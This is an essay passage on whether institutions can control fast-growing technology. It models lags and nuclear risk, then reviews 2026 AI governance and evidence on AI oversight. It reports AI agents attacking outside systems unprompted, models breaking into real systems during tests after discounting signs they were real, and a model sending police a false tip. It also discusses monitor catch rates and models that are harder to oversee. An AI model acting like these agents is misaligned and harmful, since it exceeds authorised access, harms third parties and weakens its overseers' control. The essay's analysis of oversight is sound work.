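A society might cope with growth of 2.8 times by leaving a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. No reasonable margin covers a factor of 33,000. The lag is the same length in both cases, so institutions could fall far behind even if they work as well as they always have. To keep the factor at 2.8, institutions would have to speed up tenfold when technology does. Governments took 13 years to act on the ozone layer, and even in that time power would grow about 90 times if it doubled every two years.

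The ratio between the power people have and the power they can control therefore stays constant only if lags shrink in proportion to doubling times. Even then, the absolute difference between the two would grow.

The history of computers is a reason not to treat these numbers as a forecast. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, which is roughly a 33-million-fold increase. Computers did become more dangerous, but not by anywhere near that factor. The model describes danger only if more power always needs more control, which isn't true of many technologies. It also matters whether D describes the best machine in a laboratory or the machines in general use, which may improve much more slowly.

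The model also treats the lag as a fixed number of years. If people instead learned from a fixed number of accidents, faster change would itself shorten the lag, because the accidents would come sooner. If the airline industry grew ten times as fast, investigators would soon have more crashes to study each year. But each investigation would still take months, and legislators would still have to agree on how to respond.

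### Whether AI could shorten the lag

AI might speed up efforts to control technology as well as the technology itself, but how much this helps depends on which parts of those efforts it speeds up. Suppose that a 30-year lag consists of ten years to understand a danger, ten to agree on a rule and ten to put the rule into effect. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the lag falls to 21 years. With a doubling time of two years, power still grows about 1,400-fold before control arrives. If AI makes agreement ten times faster too, the lag falls to 12 years and power grows 64-fold. The factor returns to 2.8 only if all three parts become ten times faster.

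Research is probably the easiest part to speed up, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest ways AI could help governments reach agreements. Two governments may fail to reach a deal because each would have to reveal secrets that weaken its position. They could send AI negotiators that exchange the secrets, report only the final deal and delete everything else. AI could also help check that countries keep their promises, as long as both sides trust the system.

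Some obstacles may remain even with more intelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that purchasing rules or worries about secrecy may keep officials from using the best systems. Officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. Elected leaders also serve for years at a time. A leader who has never thought about a problem may be unable to judge good advice about it within a week.

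Some opportunities also disappear before the most capable AI arrives. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of getting everything, so they could agree now to share. Once one is clearly ahead, it has no such reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should start on such problems early, though they think some other problems, such as nanotechnology, can mostly wait until AI can help.

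The most direct way to speed up decisions is to let AI make them, but this may only replace one loss of control with another. If people cannot review the decisions in time, they are in the position of the bottle manufacturer. Wiener thought anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. People can do some of that thinking beforehand, as stock exchanges do when they set the price fall that will halt trading, but this works best for dangers people have foreseen.

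### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Optimists can also point out that humanity has survived so far. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that estimates the chance of failure on the next trial as 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a failure. Counting each of the 81 years since 1945 as a trial gives 1/83, or about a 1.2 per cent chance of nuclear use in the next year.

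If the true risk is p every year, the chance of 81 peaceful years is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent. An annual risk much above that is hard to reconcile with the record, but the record is consistent with much lower risks. A risk of one in a million, for example, would make 81 years of peace almost certain.

Laplace's rule is only for people who know nothing beyond how often something has happened. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts that Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises could be far more confident. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) mentions a less sensible result, in which the rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of living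 another year and an 80-year-old man a better chance, 81/82.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can draw on more than the fact that it hasn't happened. Hellman compares the years since 1955 to tosses of a coin that has always landed tails. Someone who saw the coin wobble on its edge before falling, as it did during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, would trust it less than someone who knew only the results. He puts the risk at around 1 per cent a year. Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019), reached 1.1 per cent by combining history with surveys of experts and forecasters, but she warned that the figure is deceptively precise. One study she cites put the risk of an accidental war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year, with a range from 0.02 to 7 per cent.

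Clauset calculated that the long peace between great powers is still too short to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't settle whether the risk of war has fallen. If the risk hasn't changed since 1823, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any century is about 43 per cent, according to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

All these estimates are of risk per year, which could rise if change speeds up. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of the total risk from 1955 to 2021, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of that time. If so, the danger comes mostly from crises. If crises came ten times as often, a risk of 1.2 per cent a year would become roughly 12 per cent, and a decade would carry as much risk as a century at the old rate, about 70 per cent. The 81 years would then be equivalent to only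 about eight years of experience at the new speed.

A good reply is that faster change also gets the world through its dangerous period sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have argued that acceleration can reduce the total chance of catastrophe, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and become willing to pay more for safety as they grow richer. If the number of crises is fixed, meeting them faster doesn't add to the total risk, provided people handle each one equally well. Kennedy's week of deliberation suggests that they might not if they had less time.

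### Whether survivors see a biased record

A more radical objection is that humanity's survival is no evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this argument about planet-destroying disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any intelligent beings will find that their planet has survived that long, however often such disasters destroy other planets.

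In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the idea to disasters that might have killed everyone but didn't. Suppose a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Each period then has a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors looking back would typically find eruptions in 5/55, or one in eleven, of past periods, although the true frequency is 5.5 times as high.

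Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that arithmetic but argues that it leaves out how unlikely survival would be if eruptions were that common. The chance of surviving eleven periods is 0.55^11, or about 0.14 per cent, if eruptions happen in half of them, and about 39 per cent if they happen in one in eleven. Someone who has survived eleven periods and finds traces of one eruption should take both facts into account, and together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. In a long record, the low chance of surviving frequent eruptions cancels out the bias in what survivors observe, so people can use the observed frequency without adjusting it.

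Thomas illustrates the point with a Martian whose own survival was never at risk. If she studied the Earth's history, she would conclude from its long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence, so he should draw the same conclusion, even though he could not have been there to observe a fatal eruption.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* questions whether the absence of nuclear catastrophe shows that the risk was low. It compares this absence with the way the laws of physics seem adjusted to allow life. Some people infer from those laws that God exists, and others reply that there may be many universes, of which only the habitable ones contain observers. The paper argues that if this reply works, a similar one works for nuclear war, since there may be many worlds and we could only be in one that escaped. But many worlds would only make it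 likely that some world escaped. Our own escape is still more likely if the risk was low.

The objection is also weakest for nuclear war, because most estimates include many survivors. If nuclear wars were common, many people would be alive after one to read about it. So the 81 years are real evidence, but only about the weapons, governments and pace of events of that period. They can't show how people would handle a danger they have never faced.

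### Mistakes that nobody survives

Societies have usually learned to control technology by surviving its failures. America had about 10,000 recorded boiler explosions in forty years, and engineers learned from them to build safer boilers. If each explosion had carried a one in a thousand chance of ending civilisation, this method would almost certainly have failed, because the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

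A catastrophe could stop people from learning from their mistakes even if it didn't kill everyone. A dictator who used AI to take permanent control of a country could prevent its people from ever correcting the mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a similar worry about decisions in space, because whoever first settled other star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely. They suggest that countries could agree to wait before sending anyone.

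People can sometimes learn from smaller failures instead. Hellman gives the example of Concorde, which had no deaths before July 2000 and then, after one crash, statistically became the most dangerous airliner. A tyre had burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, which caused a fire. Concorde's tyres had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10 per cent of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Investigators could have seen the danger years earlier by studying how often these smaller failures occurred.

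Learning from near-misses is the best answer to irreversibility, but faster change makes it harder. Concorde's engineers had about 24 years of commercial flights to study, and the aircraft stayed largely the same, yet they still missed the danger. If a technology changes completely every two years, most of its near-misses will have happened to versions that nobody uses now. Engineers can avoid this problem only if new versions fail in the same ways as old ones, or if somebody holds each version back long enough to find out how it fails.

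## Whether control of AI is keeping pace with its capabilities

In 2026 the head of a leading AI company proposed a law that would delay each new version of AI until people had time to find out how it fails. AI is the current test of the idea that a technology's power outgrows people's control of it, because many of the people building AI say it is improving faster than they can make it safe. Much of the evidence for and against this comes from AI companies.

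### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and wrote the January essay on technological adolescence, became more worried during the year about how slowly politics moves. In June, he compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. On 12 September, he called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow how fast they improve frontier models, the most capable ones.

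Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the start-up Hugging Face, without being asked. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

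His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

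Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. It assumes that there is a period when AI is advanced enough for researchers to see its dangers but not yet powerful enough to make them irreversible, and that the faults of today's models resemble those of later ones.

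On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier AI companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposal would also let regulators block dangerous models and have a qualified agency set capability levels that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

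The most unusual part would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

The limit would prevent a runaway, but progress could still be very fast. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and could build the next in two weeks. After 26 generations, or one year, capability would have grown about 67-million-fold. A 90-day wait between generations would allow only about four generations a year, so capability would grow 16-fold.

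Anthropic now holds back its own new frontier models for 14 days. It has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. At that rate, tasks get about 27 per cent longer in six weeks, so the delay matters, but it is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

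### Rivals who agree and companies that keep going

Amodei's competitors quickly supported him. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and that safety concerns would delay its IPO until at least 2027, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The newsletter writer Alberto also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. But Outlook India points out that Altman and Musk did not endorse the whole plan, and that DeepMind kept advancing its models. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November.

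In August, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the United States prepare this option now, starting with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

Agreement has not led to much restraint, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The companies are in the same position as the two rival countries in the earlier example, which helps to explain why Amodei wants a law.

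David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told AI companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Anthropic delayed its training without a law requiring it, which supports his point. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called even a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

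### Trump and China

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), though he acknowledged a need for some regulation. He later called the fears a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But his economic adviser Kevin Hassett called Amodei's suggestions "actually pretty sensible" and thought they could be a model for the private sector, according to The Business Times' *Whoever wins AI wins*.

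Whether a slowdown would give China the lead depends on how long it lasts. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and usually less. A six-week delay would probably preserve most of that lead. A delay of a year or two would eliminate it unless China also slowed down, so the longer pause that Amodei would find most useful requires Chinese cooperation.

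Chinese officials and state media criticized the Anthropic CEO's proposal to curb China's AI development. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed the proposal to Anthropic's business interests. The state-run newspaper also argued, in an editorial quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, that excluding China would itself make a loss of control more likely.

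Amodei wants China to cooperate while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips. Chinese leaders may therefore suspect that the real aim is to lock in an American advantage, as Soviet leaders suspected of the American nuclear plan of 1946. But chip controls may be the main way to slow China if it refuses to cooperate, so Amodei can't easily stop supporting them. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

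### Those who want a ban and those who doubt the alarm

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a new cabinet-level agency. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) likewise urged governments not to wait for another warning.

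Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI, who thinks a 60-to-90-day wait would still let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. If so, approving models one at a time might only legitimize dangerous work.

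A ban has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which models are too close to superintelligence before anyone has built it. Inspectors could more easily enforce a limit on computing power. But METR, which evaluates AI systems, is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power it uses for training, so such a limit would leave much of the acceleration unaffected.

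Other critics think the alarm is self-interested or wrong. Sacks suspects that established companies want rules that would hold back newer rivals, and that they fear lawsuits if their products enable a damaging attack. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but doesn't mention the officials who could shut it down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming and instead fears the people who own the technology.

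Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, likes Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic means it. He says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. But Amodei says states should be free to go further than a federal law. Anthropic could settle the doubt about its motives by campaigning for a strict bill. Whether the danger is real is a separate question, and evidence from inside the companies is more useful for answering it.

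### Signs that the gap is widening

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found no part of the work that Claude did with full autonomy.

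Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure deserves caution. It also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude finished its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, partly because Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work.

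METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled is a more direct measure, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees estimated the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those estimates little weight.

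Outsiders can't easily check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the details means the public has to trust METR.

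In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, in which case Anthropic had not recognised it.

Several companies also failed to keep their models inside tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their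 models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

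These incidents did little harm, and human mistakes contributed to the break-ins. That is only partly reassuring, because companies will keep making mistakes and their models are becoming more capable.

People are also supervising far more activity than they can read. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, but staff see only about 50 of them. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to rely on people less.

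In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Rodriguez gives OpenAI's Astra model as an example of what can follow. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Astra's testers then told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

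### Signs that control is keeping up

AI can also speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research, the gap between control and capabilities need not widen.

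The agents had an advantage because somebody had already identified each fault and found a way to measure it. Choosing what to work on is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models which of two safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. AI may therefore be much better at fixing known problems than at noticing new ones.

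How two AI companies handled some dangerous discoveries in cryptography is better evidence of control. On 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

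The official response began before the public announcement, whereas American regulators took about six decades to deal with leaded petrol. It helped that a substitute existed. American officials had feared that future quantum computers would break the old standards, so they began looking for new ones in 2016 and published the first in 2024.

But the danger remains until everyone has switched. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may find them too, perhaps within six to twelve months, which is how far Amodei thinks Chinese models trail. The episode also depended on both companies choosing to warn the government.

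Models' weakness at open-ended research also gives people more time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. Newer models, which had prior knowledge of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results.

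AI has had major successes as well as these failures. In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). AI probably did better here partly because a proof is easier to check than a research plan. Its weakness at open-ended research limits how much control people need over it for now, but doesn't increase the control they have. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

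### What governments promised and what binds

Governments did a lot about AI in 2026, but few of their measures carry penalties.

| Measure | Date | What it asks for | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Makers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks | Fines |
| California's frontier AI law | In force from January 2026 | Companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
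| American executive order | June 2026 | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | None, officially |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | Anthropic withdraws the models | Legal penalties |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors | None |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | None |
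| Talks on autonomous weapons | Decision of 21 November 2026 | Experts draft rules within two years | Undecided |

The American government showed in June that it can act quickly. An executive order offered a voluntary system for inspecting new models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The Commerce Department also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

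So companies may comply with a voluntary measure if the government can threaten them in some other way. But in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not explain how the framework works. Outsiders can't judge whether it makes models safer, and companies can't plan around a standard they haven't seen.

Trump and the companies signed the White House accord only 17 days after Amodei's September essay. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it will double once between the signing and that deadline.

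International agreements have been weaker or slower. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Governments began talking about autonomous weapons when computers had only recently become good at recognising objects in photographs. They talked for 13 years before agreeing to draft rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

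As with nuclear weapons, control came fastest where one government could act alone. Agreements among many parties came quickly only when they were voluntary.

Legal penalties may not be enough either. Bullock describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar company, so a $1 million fine would cost it about a millionth of its value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says Anthropic prepared one safety framework for the California law and uses a different one in practice. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

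### Measurements that would show which way the gap is moving

Some of the figures companies publish are hard to interpret. The monitor that blocked one in 47,000 decisions may have blocked so few because the agents behaved well or because it missed many harmful decisions. Anthropic could find out by having testers secretly plant harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. If all 21,000 blocked decisions were harmful, about 1,100 others got through in August if the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful decisions, or about 21,000 if it catches half. A catch rate that rises as models become more capable would be good evidence that the gap is narrowing.

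The share of computing power that goes to safety is less informative, because a larger share would not prove that the work succeeded. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety.

The time between a model's misbehaviour and its discovery is a better measure, because people can compare it with the speed of AI progress. In the Philadelphia case it was two months, while the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. Control would be falling further behind if the doubling time fell to two months and companies still took two months to notice such incidents. It would be catching up if they noticed within days and could show that they weren't missing others.

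The share of research that AI leads should be compared with the results of tests of this kind. If that share rises to 60 per cent and outside testers find that people can still detect and stop harmful work, control may be keeping up. Fully autonomous research on new models would be much more worrying if testers could not tell whether those models were safe, as happened with Astra. METR or another outside group would have to publish enough evidence for others to check the result.

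Laws need a different test, which is whether anyone can stop a company that wants to go ahead. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that the American government can. It would be stronger evidence of control if regulators held back a model under a public standard and allowed its release only after the company had fixed a specific fault.

There will be some evidence soon. The auditors and minimum standards are due by the end of January, and Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if its safety work isn't ready. If it extends the delay while its rivals keep releasing models, that will show that a company can hold back under competition, and the reaction of its customers and investors will show how much the company loses by doing so.
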